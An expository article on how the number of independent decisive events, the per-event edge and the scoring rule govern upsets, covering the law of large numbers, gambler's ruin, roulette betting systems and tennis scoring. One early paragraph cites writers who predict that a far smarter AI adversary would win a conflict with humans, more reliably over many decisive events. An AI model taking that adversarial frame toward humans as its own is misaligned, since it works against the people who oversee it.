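# How the number of decisive events changes the chance of an upset between unequal sides

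## What is a decisive event, and why does the number of them matter?

If a coin lands heads 55% of the time, a bet on heads in a single toss loses 45 times in 100. A bet that heads will outnumber tails over 1,001 tosses of the same coin loses fewer than once in 1,000 times. The same arithmetic applies to any contest between unequal sides that consists of repeated trials, and it explains much about when the weaker side wins.

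A decisive event is a single trial, such as a point, goal, game, battle or attempt, whose result counts directly towards the outcome of the whole contest. In football, goals are decisive events but passes are not, because only goals enter the score. A side's edge is the amount by which its chance of winning one decisive event exceeds one half, so a side that wins 55% of events has an edge of 0.05, or five percentage points. Before the contest starts, the side more likely to win is the favourite and the other is the underdog. An upset occurs when the underdog wins the whole contest, not just a single event within it.

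Events are independent if the result of one does not change the chances in another. Variance measures how widely results spread around their average, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the results. The aggregation rule turns the results of the single events into a winner. The familiar rule is "most wins", but others can reverse the conclusion.

Some writers on AI predict that an adversary much smarter than humans would win a conflict with them, even though these writers cannot predict its moves. Similarly, a spectator can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat an amateur without knowing how the game will go. The prediction about AI is more reliable if such a conflict would involve many decisive events rather than a few.

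### Lead and random spread

Suppose a side wins each event with chance p, the events are independent, and the side with more wins takes the contest. If each win counts as +1 and each loss as −1, the running total is the side's lead. Each event adds 2p − 1 to the lead on average, which is twice the side's edge of p − 1/2. The expected lead after n events is n(2p − 1), so it grows in proportion to n.

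The random part grows more slowly. Each event contributes a variance of 4p(1 − p), which is very close to 1 when the sides are nearly equal. Variances of independent events add, so the variance of the lead over n events is 4np(1 − p) (Martín, Martínez and Buldú, 2026, *Beyond the Federer paradox in tennis*). The standard deviation is the square root of that, or roughly √n. With a hundred times as many events, the expected lead is a hundred times larger, but the random spread is only ten times larger.

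The favourite's chance depends on the ratio of its expected lead to the standard deviation of that lead, which for small edges is about 2 × edge × √n. Under the normal (bell-shaped) curve, the favourite wins about 84% of the time when this ratio is one, 98% when it is two, and 99.9% when it is three. The figures for a side that wins 55% of events are as follows.

| Events | Expected lead | Standard deviation of the lead | Favourite wins | Upset |
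|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 100.1 | 31.5 | 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The third column shows that chance moves the lead by far more over 1,001 events than over 11, so luck does not cancel out in a long contest. Luck matters less in the longer contest because the expected lead grows even faster.

*A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers* (Seneta, 2013) traces the law to a theorem of Jacob Bernoulli, published in 1713. The theorem states that as trials are repeated, the share of successes approaches the underlying chance of success. Abraham de Moivre complained that Bernoulli and his nephew Nicolaus had established only "very wide limits" for the deviations, and in 1733 he supplied a much sharper result based on the square root of the number of trials. Nicolaus gave the example of 14,000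 trials with a success chance of 18/35, or 51.4%, where the expected number of successes is 7,200. By modern calculation, the chance that the count falls outside the range from 7,037 to 7,363 is about 0.57%. Even 7,037 is a majority of 14,000, so a side with a 51.4% chance of winning each event would almost never lose a contest of that length.

Martín and colleagues also derive the square root in another, perhaps more intuitive, way. An improvement in one event can change the winner of the contest only if the other events split evenly. They call such a point decisive, but "pivotal" is a better word here, since every point that counts towards the result is a decisive event in the wider sense. Between equal sides, each event has about a 25% chance of being pivotal in a contest of 11 events, 8% in one of 101 and 2.5% in one of 1,001. The importance of each event falls as one over √n while the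 number of events rises as n, so the total effect of a small improvement in all of them rises as √n. A side that goes from 50% to 51% in every event raises its chance of winning the contest to about 53% over 11 events, 58% over 101 and 74% over 1,001.

### How many events are enough?

The ratio of lead to spread grows in proportion to the edge, but only with the square root of the number of events, n. If the edge halves, it takes four times as many events to restore the ratio, so the number needed for a reliable result is inversely proportional to the square of the edge. For the favourite to win 95% of the time, n must be roughly 0.68 divided by the square of the edge. The contest needs about 65 events if the favourite wins 60% of them, about 270 at 55%, and about 6,800 at 51%.

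Ordinary coin tosses offer a smaller edge than any of these. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, collected 350,757 tosses from 48 people and found that the coins landed with their starting side up 50.8% of the time. Someone who bet on the starting side would have only about a 69% chance of winning a majority of 1,001 tosses, and would need more than 10,000 tosses to raise that chance to 95%. Bartoš and colleagues calculated that knowing the starting side would earn a gambler an average of 19 dollars over 1,000 one-dollar bets. The standard deviation of the total is about 32 dollars, so the gambler would still lose money roughly a quarter of the time. Establishing the bias also took a very large experiment. Two earlier experimenters made 20,000 tosses each, and their coins landed on the starting side 10,231 and 10,014 times,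 which observers at the time considered ambiguous.

The same law holds when the sides do not meet directly. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) compared an imaginary forecaster who knows the true chance of every event with one whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points. He scored both by the squared distance between forecast and outcome. On a single question, the random swing in the score is about ten times as large as the average penalty for the error. Over 100 questions, the swing in the average score shrinks to the size of the penalty, and the worse forecaster still comes out ahead 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, that falls to 2%. These figures match the table because a side that wins 55% of events also has an average gain per event one tenth the size of the random spread. MacKay himself won his department's prediction tournament for the 2010 football World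 Cup, over 64 matches, by a margin of 0.002. By his own rule of thumb, a convincing margin would have been about 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably got lucky.

### Number, edge and rule

Arguments about upsets often fail to separate the number of events, the size of the edge and the rule that combines the events into a result. A one-sided result in a long contest is weak evidence of a large gap in ability, because a small edge over many events can produce it just as well. A side with a 60% chance of winning each of 25 events has about the same chance of winning the contest as a side with a 55% chance in each of 101.

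Lengthening a baseball playoff from five games to seven barely changes the chance of an upset, because the better team has only a small edge in each game. According to Science News' *May the Best Team Win*, the team with the stronger record wins only 56% of games. If that were its chance in every game of a playoff, it would win a best-of-five series about 61% of the time and a best-of-seven about 63%. *Are seven-game baseball playoffs fairer than five-game series* also allows for home advantage and finds no significant difference between the two lengths. A full season is much longer, but the favourite has to finish ahead of every other team, some of them nearly as good, and Science News reports that the strongest team ends up with the best record only about 30% of the time. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012), which models a league mathematically, finds that the number of games each team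 must play before the best one reliably finishes first grows with the square of the number of teams. This is because the expected records of the top two teams are closer together in a larger league, and the number of games needed to separate them grows as the inverse square of that gap.

The edge already includes the luck within each event. In *Seeding for Success*, a study of chance in tabletop games, Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025) prove this for games with shuffled cards or dice. A player may have a 90% chance of winning with one deal and only 20% with the next, but if every deal is independent, the number of wins over many games has exactly the same distribution as if the player had the average chance in each. The proof fails when events are linked. When two players replay the same poker deal with their seats swapped, each of them gets the good cards once, and in the study's experiments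 the variance per game fell from 0.249 to 0.113. Links more often work against the favourite, as in the video game Counter-Strike, where Parshakov (2026), in *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs*, estimates that fifteen rounds provide only as much information as about seven independent ones.

A side's edge can also depend on how much effort it chooses to make. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, study two contestants who choose how much effort to put into each of several simultaneous battles. If the two are equal and one raises its effort slightly in every battle, it gains a small edge in each, and with enough battles that edge makes it nearly certain to win a majority. A slight increase in effort across all battles is therefore worth more when there are more of them, which gives each contestant a stronger incentive to make it.

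All of this assumes what economists call majority rule, under which the side that wins more than half of the events takes the whole prize. A race to a fixed target is often equivalent. *Budget-Constrained Multi-Battle Contests* (2016) defines the winner as the side that first accumulates a given amount of value from its battles. A best-of-seven series is one such race. It stops when one side has four wins, but the unplayed games could not have changed the winner.

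Other rules give very different answers from the same events. If one win is enough, a side that wins 55% of events succeeds at least once in 11 attempts about 99.98% of the time. If it must win every event, its chance over 11 events is about 0.14%, and even over two events its chance is only 30%, which makes it the underdog. Both rules apply in the same contest, because when one side needs a single success, the other must prevent them all. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, study this pairing, with an attacker who must break through at one target and a defender who must hold every target. More events help the attacker here, even one who would lose most of them, so whether a long contest favours the stronger side depends on the rule.

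Under the remaining rule, first to a lead, play continues until one side is a set number of wins ahead. A side that wins 55% of events reaches a lead of three before its opponent about 65% of the time, and a lead of ten about 88% of the time. The number of events depends on the required lead and is not fixed in advance. Contests work in much the same way when each side stakes a limited stock of money or men and plays until one stock is gone.

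## How does a small edge ruin a gambler?

Gambler's ruin is one of the oldest problems in probability theory. Two players bet against each other, one unit at a time, until one of them is ruined, with nothing left to bet. The solution gives the exact chance that a player with a small edge, or a large stock of money, will win.

### A problem about three dice

In 1656 the French mathematician Blaise Pascal sent his colleague Pierre de Fermat a problem he considered his hardest. Fermat's friend Pierre de Carcavi described it that September in a letter to the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens, translated in *Correspondence of Huygens Regarding Games of Chance* (2009). Two players share each throw of three dice. The first player earns a point when the dice total 11, and the second when they total 14. If the opponent has any points, the new point cancels one of those instead of adding to the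 player's own score. Whoever reaches 12 points first wins.

Three dice can total 11 in 27 ways and 14 in 15 ways, so the first player wins an average of 9 points in every 14, or 64%. Fermat answered at once that the first player could offer odds of 1,156 to 1 on winning the game, but not 1,157 to 1. Huygens replied to Carcavi in October with a general rule. He saw that the first player to lead by 12 points wins, so odds of 9 to 5 on each point become odds of 9¹² to 5¹² on the game, or about 1,156.8 to 1. The second player therefore wins fewer than one game in 1,000, despite winning more than a third of the points.

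Huygens published the problem in 1657 as the last of five exercises at the end of *De Ratiociniis in Ludo Aleae*, his treatise on games of chance. In the preface, he remarked that the French mathematicians had hidden their methods. He also left his own exercises unexplained, partly because writing out the reasoning would have been too much work and partly to give his readers something to do.

In the published exercise, Huygens replaced the cancelling points with a stock that changes hands, described in modern accounts as tokens. Each player starts with 12 tokens, the loser of each point gives one to the winner, and the game ends when one player holds all 24. A player must win 12 more points than the opponent to take all the tokens, so this is the same game, and Pulskamp obtains the same odds in *Solution to Huygen's Fifth Exercise* (2009). Jacob Bernoulli later restated the problem for players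 who start with different numbers of coins, m and n, and have any odds of winning each round (*Methods and Conversations in (Post)Modern Thermodynamics*, 2023).

### The chance of reaching a target

Suppose a player starts with i units. In each independent event, the player wins one unit with chance p or loses one with chance q = 1 − p, stopping at N units or zero. If the opponent starts with N − i units, reaching N means winning everything the opponent has. The derivation below follows *Gambler's Ruin Problem* (Sigman, 2009).

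Let P(i) be the chance of reaching N before zero from a stock of i. At the two ends there is nothing left to play for, so P(0) = 0 and P(N) = 1. Anywhere in between, the first event moves the player up to i + 1 or down to i − 1, and from there the player faces the same problem again:

P(i) = p × P(i + 1) + q × P(i − 1)

Since p + q = 1, the left side equals p × P(i) + q × P(i). Collecting the terms in p on one side and those in q on the other gives:

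P(i + 1) − P(i) = (q/p) × [P(i) − P(i − 1)]

Each extra unit therefore adds q/p times as much to the player's chance as the unit before it. If the first unit adds an amount d, the second adds d(q/p), the third adds d(q/p)², and so on. P(i) is the sum of the first i of these additions, which form a geometric series:

P(i) = d × (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − q/p)

All N additions together must come to 1, because P(N) = 1. This fixes d, and substituting it gives the gambler's ruin formula:

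P(i) = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

In a fair game q/p is 1, so every unit adds 1/N to the chance of success, which is i/N. If both players start with i units, N is 2i and the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + (q/p)^i). The odds are then p^i to q^i, the rule Huygens found.

Abraham de Moivre published a different proof in 1711, which LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin* describes. He gave the players' counters imaginary values that made the unfair game fair. The bottom counter in the first player's pile is worth q/p, the next (q/p)², and so on to the top, and the values continue from the top of the opponent's pile down to its bottom. The players always stake their top counters, so the opponent's stake is always worth q/p times the first player's. The first player wins the opponent's stake with chance p and loses their own with chance q, so their average gain is zero. If the whole game is also fair in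 these values, multiplying each player's chance of winning it by the value of the other's starting pile must give the same result for both players, and the formula follows. The argument also needs a proof that a game made of fair bets is still fair when it stops, which modern probability theory supplies.

### Doubling 100 dollars at roulette

An American roulette wheel has 38 slots, of which 18 are red, 18 black and 2 green. A player who bets a dollar on red wins a dollar if the ball lands on red and loses the dollar otherwise. The chance of winning is 18/38, or 47.4%, so the casino wins 52.6% of bets, an edge of 2.6 percentage points. Gamblers instead use "house edge" to mean the average share of each stake that the casino keeps. For a bet on red, that is 20/38 − 18/38 = 1/19, or 5.3%, twice the edge as defined earlier.

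A player with 100 dollars who wants to double it can bet everything on one spin or divide the money into smaller bets. In the formula, q/p is 10/9 and i is the number of bets the starting money would cover. The last column of the table is 1/19 of the amount staked.

| Size of each bet | Chance of doubling | Average number of bets | Average total staked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 47% | 1 | $100 | $5 |
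| $20 | 37% | 24 | $489 | $26 |
| $10 | 26% | 92 | $918 | $48 |
| $1 | 0.003% | 1,900 | $1,900 | $100 |

The house edge is the same in every row; only the number of bets differs. With one-dollar bets, the player stakes the same money repeatedly, and the casino keeps an average of 5.3 cents of every dollar staked. Over 1,900 bets, those losses add up to almost the entire 100 dollars. In *The Gambler's Ruin*, Norton (2022) works through a similar case with 50 units and finds a 99.5% chance of ruin with single-unit bets, against 52.6% if the player stakes everything at once. He advises anyone who must gamble in an unfair game to make the largest bets possible, and a theorem shows that such bold play is best in these games.

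A casino's profit becomes nearly certain over thousands of bets because its expected winnings grow faster than the spread of its total result. Haghani's explanation in *The science of the casino*, that the variance fades, is true of the average result per bet but not of the total, whose spread keeps growing.

A larger bankroll does little to help someone who makes small bets. In *Gambler's Ruin*, Meyer (2013) considers a player who starts with 500 dollars, bets one dollar at a time and wants to win 100 more. In a fair game the player would succeed five times out of six. At roulette the chance is less than 1 in 37,000, even for a player who starts with a million dollars. When p is below one half, the chance of success is always less than (p/q) raised to the power of the intended profit, however much money the player brings.

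A small edge ruins a gambler because the player's money tends to drift downwards. As Norton explains, a player who reaches the target will probably do so early, through a run of luck. Without that luck, the player's money falls further and further below the target, and a larger bankroll mostly prolongs the decline. Even a player who starts with 40 dollars and wants to win just 10 more with one-dollar bets has only about a 34.5% chance, and unlimited money would raise that only to 34.9%.

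### A strong side with few resources

The casino has both the edge and the larger stock of money. To separate their effects, suppose that one side wins 55% of events but starts with only 5 units, while its opponent starts with 50. The ratio q/p is now 9/11, and the formula gives the stronger side a 63% chance of taking everything. In a fair game with the same stocks, its chance would be 5/55, or 9%. An edge of five percentage points thus outweighs a tenfold disadvantage in resources, and a side that won only 53.5% of events would have an even chance.

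The table gives the chance of total victory for a side that wins 55% of events, depending on how much each side starts with.

| Stronger side's stock | Opponent has 5 | Opponent has 50 | Opponent has unlimited resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 73% | 63% | 63% |
| 10 | 91% | 87% | 87% |
| 20 | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The stronger side's own stock matters far more than its opponent's. Once the opponent has 50 units, giving it more makes almost no difference, because a stronger side that survives long enough to win 50 units is very unlikely to lose them all again. Against an opponent with unlimited resources, the stronger side is the underdog if it starts with one unit, even though it is more likely to win each event, and it needs at least 4 units to become the favourite.

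Nearly all of the danger comes early, when a run of losses can ruin the side with the edge before it has built up a reserve. When that side starts with 5 units and loses to an opponent with 50, the contest ends within 25 events half the time and within 100 events 87% of the time. The contests it wins last about 440 events on average. If it doubles its stock to 10 units, its remaining risk of ruin falls from 37% to 13%, and at 20 units the risk is below 2%.

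Sigman applies the same formula to an insurance company that earns one dollar a day but on some days must pay a two-dollar claim. The company gains a dollar on days without a claim and loses a dollar on days with one. If it starts with 5 dollars in reserve and 55% of days pass without a claim, it is profitable on average but still has a 37% chance of eventually going bankrupt.

Against an opponent with unlimited resources, the risk of ruin is (q/p)^i. For a small edge this is close to e^(−4 × edge × i), where e is about 2.718, so a side with half the edge needs about twice the starting stock to be equally safe. To keep the risk of ruin below 5%, a side needs 8 units if it wins 60% of events, 15 if it wins 55%, and 75 if it wins 51%. In a contest of fixed length, by contrast, a side with half the edge needs four times as many events to have the same chance of winning. The two results are consistent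 because larger stocks also make the contest longer.

### Playing until ruin and playing a fixed number of events

Two gamblers each start with 100 dollars and make one-dollar bets on red, facing the same house edge. One stops after exactly 100 bets. This gambler loses about 5 dollars on average, finishes ahead a little over a quarter of the time, and can go broke only by losing every bet. Over 1,000 bets, the chance of finishing ahead falls below 5%. The other gambler plays until the money has doubled or gone, and has a 0.003% chance of doubling it.

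A fixed number of events limits how much the edge can accumulate. There is no such limit when the two sides play until one runs out of money.

The order of the results also matters if a side can run out of resources. A side that wins 55% of events has a 16% chance of failing to win a majority of 101 events. If it starts with 5 units and gains or loses one on each event, it has about a 32% chance of going broke within those 101 events. In some of those cases, it would have won a majority if it had been able to continue.

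If both sides have ample and equal stocks, play until ruin can instead identify the stronger side in fewer events than a contest of fixed length. When each side starts with 15 units, the side that wins 55% of events wins all the units 95% of the time, after an average of about 136 events. A contest of fixed length needs about 270 events to be equally reliable. Play until ruin is shorter on average because it ends early when one side quickly builds a large lead, while close contests continue.

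### Fair games and betting systems

Even in a fair game, where neither side has an edge, a player with finite money will eventually lose everything to an opponent with unlimited money. The player's chance of winning all the money is i/N, where i is the player's starting money and N is the two sides' total. This chance shrinks to zero as the opponent's money grows without limit. For example, a player who starts with 100 dollars has a one-half chance of reaching 200 before going broke, then a one-half chance of reaching 400, and so on. A player who never stops must survive an endless series of these even chances, so ruin is certain.

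Ruin is certain in a fair game, but it may take a very long time. A player who starts with 100 dollars and makes one-dollar bets has about a 68% chance of having money left after 10,000 bets, and about an 8% chance after a million. The average time to ruin is infinite because a small share of players last for an enormous number of bets.

In a LibreTexts exercise, a casino owner claims that he would make plenty of money even without the two green slots on the roulette wheel, because customers would keep playing until they had lost everything. If a casino with a million dollars and a customer with 100 bet one dollar at a time on such a wheel until one of them is broke, the customer loses 99.99% of the time. In the remaining 1 case in 10,001, the customer takes the whole million, which on average exactly balances the casino's gains from all the others. The casino's large reserves make it likely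 to outlast any one customer, but without a house edge it would have no average profit to pay its staff. The average game would also last 100 million bets, or 190 years at one bet a minute.

Many gamblers have tried to overcome the house edge by varying the size of their bets. In the best-known system, the player bets one dollar, doubles the bet after every loss and returns to one dollar after a win. The first win recovers the earlier losses and adds a dollar of profit. A player with 63 dollars can afford six bets in a row, of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 dollars. On even-money bets at American roulette, the chance of losing all six is (20/38)⁶, or 2.1%, so the player wins a dollar 97.9% of the time and otherwise loses 63 dollars. The average result is a loss of 36 cents on total bets averaging 6.85 dollars, or 1/19 of the money staked, which is the same as the house edge on a single bet.

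The same calculation applies to every other system. A player can use past results to choose the size of the next bet or to decide when to stop, but not to predict where the ball will land. Each bet therefore loses an average of 1/19 of its stake, and the average total loss is 1/19 of the average total staked. A system can replace many small losses with a few large ones, or the reverse, but it cannot produce an average profit. The doubling system would work only for a player with unlimited money and time at a table with no maximum bet.

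A betting system can change the chance of reaching a particular target. The player who tries to double 63 dollars with the doubling system must complete 63 rounds without six straight losses in any of them, and succeeds about 26% of the time. Betting one dollar on every spin would succeed 0.13% of the time, and a single bet of 63 dollars would succeed 47% of the time. The doubling system does better than constant one-dollar bets because it sometimes makes large bets and so needs to stake less money in total to reach the target. It does worse than the single bet because it stakes more.

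## How does tennis turn a few extra points into many extra wins?

Roger Federer's official record is 1,251 wins in 1,526 professional singles matches, or 82%. He won only 54% of the points in those matches, as he said in *Roger Federer Holds Court at Dartmouth Commencement* (Federer, 2024). A point is the decisive event in tennis, so an average edge of four percentage points above even on each point put him more than 30 percentage points above even over a whole match.

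In tennis, points win games, games win sets and sets win the match. To win a game, a player needs at least four points and a lead of at least two. To win a set, a player needs at least six games and a lead of two. If the score reaches six games each, a tiebreak decides the set, and the winner needs at least seven points and a lead of two. Most matches are best of three sets, but men play best of five at the four Grand Slam tournaments.

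### From one point to a whole match

Suppose a player wins each point independently with the same chance p and loses it with chance q = 1 − p. One player serves throughout each game, which is a large advantage, but we ignore the serve at first to keep the calculation simple and add it later. The steps below follow *"Game, Set, Match" Double Delight Watching a Grand Slam Tennis Match* (Peña, Das and Wu, 2026).

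The player wins the game by four points to none with chance p⁴. In a 4–1 win, the opponent wins one of the first four points, so the chance is 4p⁴q. In a 4–2 win, the opponent wins two of the first five, which can happen in ten orders, so the chance is 10p⁴q². The player can otherwise win only after the score reaches three points each, called deuce. This can happen in 20 orders, so the chance of reaching deuce is 20p³q³.

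From deuce, the players continue until one of them leads by two. This is gambler's ruin with two units each, so by Huygens's rule the odds are p² to q², and the player's chance of winning from deuce is p² / (p² + q²). Adding the four routes gives the chance of winning a game:

G = p⁴ + 4p⁴q + 10p⁴q² + 20p³q³ × p² / (p² + q²)

A player who wins 54% of points wins 8.5% of games to love, 15.6% to 15 and 18.0% to 30. The game reaches deuce 30.7% of the time, and the player wins 57.9% of those games, which adds 17.8%. In total, the player wins 59.9% of games.

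The same method works for a set, with games in place of points. A player who wins 59.9% of games wins the set by 6–4 or better 63.1% of the time and by 7–5 another 7.2%. The set reaches a tiebreak 9.7% of the time, and the player wins 62.4% of tiebreaks. In total, the player wins 76.3% of sets, and therefore 85.9% of best-of-three matches and 91.0% of best-of-five matches.

| Level | Chance of winning | Advantage over an even chance (percentage points) | Average number of points between equal players |
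|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 54.0% | 4.0 | 1 |
| Game | 59.9% | 9.9 | 6.75 |
| Set | 76.3% | 26.3 | 66 |
| Best of three sets | 85.9% | 35.9 | 165 |
| Best of five sets | 91.0% | 41.0 | 272 |

### Length matters more than nesting

The advantage grows at every level of the table, which could be due to the nesting of games and sets or to the growing number of points. Martín and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing six formats in four sports. They worked backwards from the final scores to calculate the exact chance of winning from every possible score, much as the gambler's ruin calculation does for every possible stock of money. They then measured the slope of the match-winning chance at p = 1/2, which is how many percentage points a player's chance of winning the match rises for each percentage point added to the chance of winning a point.

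| Format | Average points, N | Exact slope | √(2N/π) | Match wins with 54% of points | Points needed to win 80% of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis, best of five sets | 272 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 91.0% | 52.5% |
| Tennis, best of three sets | 165 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Volleyball | 177 | 10.2 | 10.6 | 84.8% | 53.3% |
| Table tennis, best of seven | 109 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 80.3% | 54.0% |
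| Badminton | 93 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 78.6% | 54.3% |
| Table tennis, best of five | 78 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 76.7% | 54.6% |

The fourth column gives the slope for a contest without games or sets, in which the players play N points and whoever takes more of them wins. Between equal players, the chance that a point is pivotal is about √(2/(πN)), and multiplying by N gives a slope of about √(2N/π). The exact slope is within 5% of this value in all six formats, so match length accounts for almost all of the amplification. A player who wins 54% of points would win such a contest 85% of the time over 165 points and 91% of the time over 272 points, almost the same as under real tennis scoring.

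Nesting has so little effect partly because two features of the scoring nearly cancel each other. A tennis game stops as soon as one player has won it, which saves points, and continues when the score is close. This makes the slope for a single game about 21% higher than the formula gives for a game of average length. But grouping points into games and sets loses some information, because a set won 6–0 counts for no more than a set won in a tiebreak. The excess over the formula therefore falls to about 10% for a set, 5% for a best-of-three match and 2% for a best-of-five match.

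A best-of-five match is still a more reliable test than a best-of-three match because it has about 65% more points. By the square-root law, its slope should be about 28% higher, and the exact figure is 25%. Against a player who wins 54% of points, the underdog has a 14% chance of winning a best-of-three match and a 9% chance of winning a best-of-five match.

The serve changes these results only slightly. In men's professional matches the server wins 62.7% of points and, by the game formula, about 79% of games. Sets depend on the few games that the server loses, and on tiebreaks. Martín and colleagues found that the serve lowers the slope in tennis by 6%. In volleyball, where the receiving team has the advantage, the serve raises the slope by 8%, and in badminton and table tennis it makes almost no difference.

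Peña and colleagues got much the same answer by a separate calculation, using an example in which one player wins 60% of points on serve and the other wins 55%. The better player therefore wins 45% of points when receiving, for an average of 52.5%. That player wins about 67% of sets and 79.5% of best-of-five matches. If the player had a 52.5% chance of winning each point regardless of who served, the match figure would be 80%.

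### Why Federer won less often than the model predicts

If Federer wins 54% of points, the model predicts that he will win 86% of best-of-three matches and 91% of best-of-five matches, but he won 82% of his matches overall. Most of the difference comes from using a single average for opponents of very different strength.

Suppose a player wins 57% of points against weak opponents and 51% against strong ones, and meets the two kinds equally often, for an average of 54%. Over three sets, the player beats the weak opponents about 97% of the time and the strong ones about 61%, which averages 79%. A player who won 54% of points against every opponent would win about 86% of matches. The first player wins less often because they already beat weak opponents almost every time, so the extra points there add fewer wins than the missing points against strong opponents take away.

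Martín and colleagues found the same pattern in other leading players. Among men who won more than 52% of their points, the model's predicted share of match wins was too high by an average of 5.6 percentage points. They then replaced the career average with the share of points each player won in each match. For the 1,437 Federer matches with point statistics, this version predicts that he would win 82.9% of the matches, and he won 81.7%.

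### The importance of a single point

The importance of a point is the difference between a player's chance of winning the match if they win the point and their chance if they lose it. Martín and colleagues take this definition from a 1977 paper by the statistician Carl Morris. A point's importance is also the chance that it will be pivotal.

Between equal players with no serve advantage, a player who leads a game by three points to none wins it 94% of the time. Winning the next point wins the game, while losing it reduces the chance only to 87.5%. The importance of that point within the game is the difference between these two chances, or 1/8. At deuce, the chance is 75% after winning the next point and 25% after losing it, so the importance is 1/2.

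A point's importance to the match is its importance within the game, multiplied by the game's importance within the set and the set's importance within the match. When a player leads by two sets to none, five games to none and three points to none, the next point's importance is 1/8 × 1/32 × 1/4, or 1/1,024. At deuce in the final set, with the games at 5–4, it is 1/4, which is 256 times as great.

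Games and sets make some points far more important than others, but they have little effect on the average importance of a point. The total importance of all the points in an average match equals the slope of the match-winning chance, which is how fast that chance rises with the chance of winning each point. In a best-of-five match between equals, a slope of 13.4 spread over 272 points gives an average importance of 4.9% per point. In a simple majority contest of the same length, every point has an importance of about 4.8%.

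Players may respond to these differences by saving their effort for the points that matter most. Yoshizawa, Kawamoto and Takeshita (2026), in *Rules create unequal rewards*, studied 226,795 games by 178 professionals. Two of the women each won 39% of points when receiving, but one won 30% of those games and the other 22%. Under the game formula, a player with a constant 39% chance of winning each point would win 24%. The first woman won relatively more points when level or ahead in a game and fewer when far behind. Across the whole group, players who won over 70% of their Grand Slam matches came closer to the best possible pattern than those who won under half.

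Yoshizawa and colleagues interpret this as players conserving energy, since points won in a lost game are wasted. They acknowledge that comparing different players at one time cannot show that the pattern causes success. Martín and colleagues find only small differences between players on break points, where the receiver is one point from winning the game. After they allowed for the serve and for chance, the standard deviation between players was about half a percentage point, and none of the 328 players they examined had a difference clearly distinguishable from zero. These small differences still have some predictive value. With the share of points won in a match held fixed, an advantage of one percentage point measured in other seasons multiplied a player's odds of winning that match by 1.08.

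### Winning the match with fewer points

In the 2019 Wimbledon final, Federer won 218 points and Novak Djokovic won 204, but Djokovic won the match. At Wimbledon in 2010, John Isner beat Nicolas Mahut despite winning 478 points to Mahut's 502, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Tennis's quirky scoring system can lead to some oddball results*. Federer and Mahut would have won if the matches had been decided by total points.

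Such results are possible because a large margin in one set does not carry over to the next. In *Making Tennis Fairer*, Brams, Ismail and Kilgour (2025) give the example of a player who wins two sets 6–0 and loses the other three 6–4, losing the match despite winning 24 games to 18. They calculate that, between equal players, the winner has fewer games than the loser in about 5% of best-of-five matches and about 3% of best-of-three matches. In Grand Slam matches the figure is below 2%, since opponents are seldom equal. They propose an extra tiebreak whenever one player has won more sets and the other more games.

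Martín and colleagues found that the winner took fewer than half the points in 4,530 of 96,826 matches (4.7%) on the men's professional tour between 1991 and 2025. They left out matches in which both players won the same number of points. To estimate how many such wins chance would produce, they used the share of points in each match to calculate how often a player with that share would win if points were independent. The model predicted 3,892 such wins, so the actual number was 16% higher.

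The serve explains about two thirds of that excess. A strong server may win service games without losing a point and then narrowly lose the opponent's service games. The extra points from the easy games have no further effect on the score. When Martín and colleagues included the serve in the model, the prediction rose to 4,306 matches and the excess fell to 5% (3% in best-of-three matches and 14% in best-of-five).

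The remaining excess may reflect better play on important points. About 29% of points between equal players are game points, on which one player can win the game. About 3% are set points and 1% are match points. Martín and colleagues had point-by-point records of 166 Grand Slam matches won with fewer than half the points. The winners took 49.1% of ordinary points, 51.1% of set points and 61.9% of match points. The set-point and match-point figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the winner of a set or match always wins its last point.

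It is hard for a player to win most matches while winning fewer than half of all points. Someone who wins 49% of ordinary points would need to win about 52.4% of game points to become the favourite. That would keep their overall share below half, but a slightly higher figure would push it above, because game points are so common. Set points are rare enough to leave the overall share almost unchanged, but because they are rare, the player would need to win 70% to 75% of them to become the favourite.

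The clearest real case is the Italian player Fabio Fognini, who won 49.4% of his points and 51.2% of his 774 matches. He won 32 matches despite winning fewer points than his opponent, while the model without the serve predicts about 15. His play on break points was ordinary, but he won 57% of close sets and lost many of the others heavily. Of the sets he lost, 18% ended 6–0 or 6–1, compared with 5% for Federer.

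Federer has the opposite record. He lost 36 of the 45 matches he played in which the loser won more points. Martín and colleagues credit the name "Federer paradox" to *Winning tennis matches with fewer points or games than the opponent*, an earlier study of such results. Most of the imbalance arises because Federer usually won more points than his opponent, so he had far more chances to lose in this way than to win. He lost 3.0% of the 1,197 matches in which he won more points, and won 3.9% of the 232 in which he won fewer. The model predicts a somewhat better record in close matches than he had, but the shortfall is no longer statistically significant after accounting for the serve and the number of players tested.

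### Comparing scoring systems

A scoring system can be judged by how often the better player wins and how many points it takes. Peña and colleagues score systems on a scale from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for a system in which the better player always wins, and average the scores over a range of possible abilities. An ordinary tennis game scores almost exactly the same as a best-of-nine contest in points, but between equal players it lasts 6.75 points on average, compared with 7.5 for the best-of-nine.

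They also compared a best-of-five-set match with two systems that have no sets. In the first, the players play a best of 45 games, and if they reach 22 games each, they continue until one leads by two. In the second, they play up to 60 games and settle a 30–30 tie with a tiebreak to ten points. Each cell gives the better player's chance of winning and the average number of points.

| Points won on serve by each player | Best of five sets | Best of 45 games | Best of 60 games |
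|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 95.2%, 221 points | 95.6%, 244 points | 97.5%, 330 points |
| 80% and 60% | 99.8%, 177 points | 99.8%, 211 points | 99.9%, 286 points |
| 90% and 80% | 91.3%, 254 points | 94.4%, 457 points | 85.6%, 292 points |

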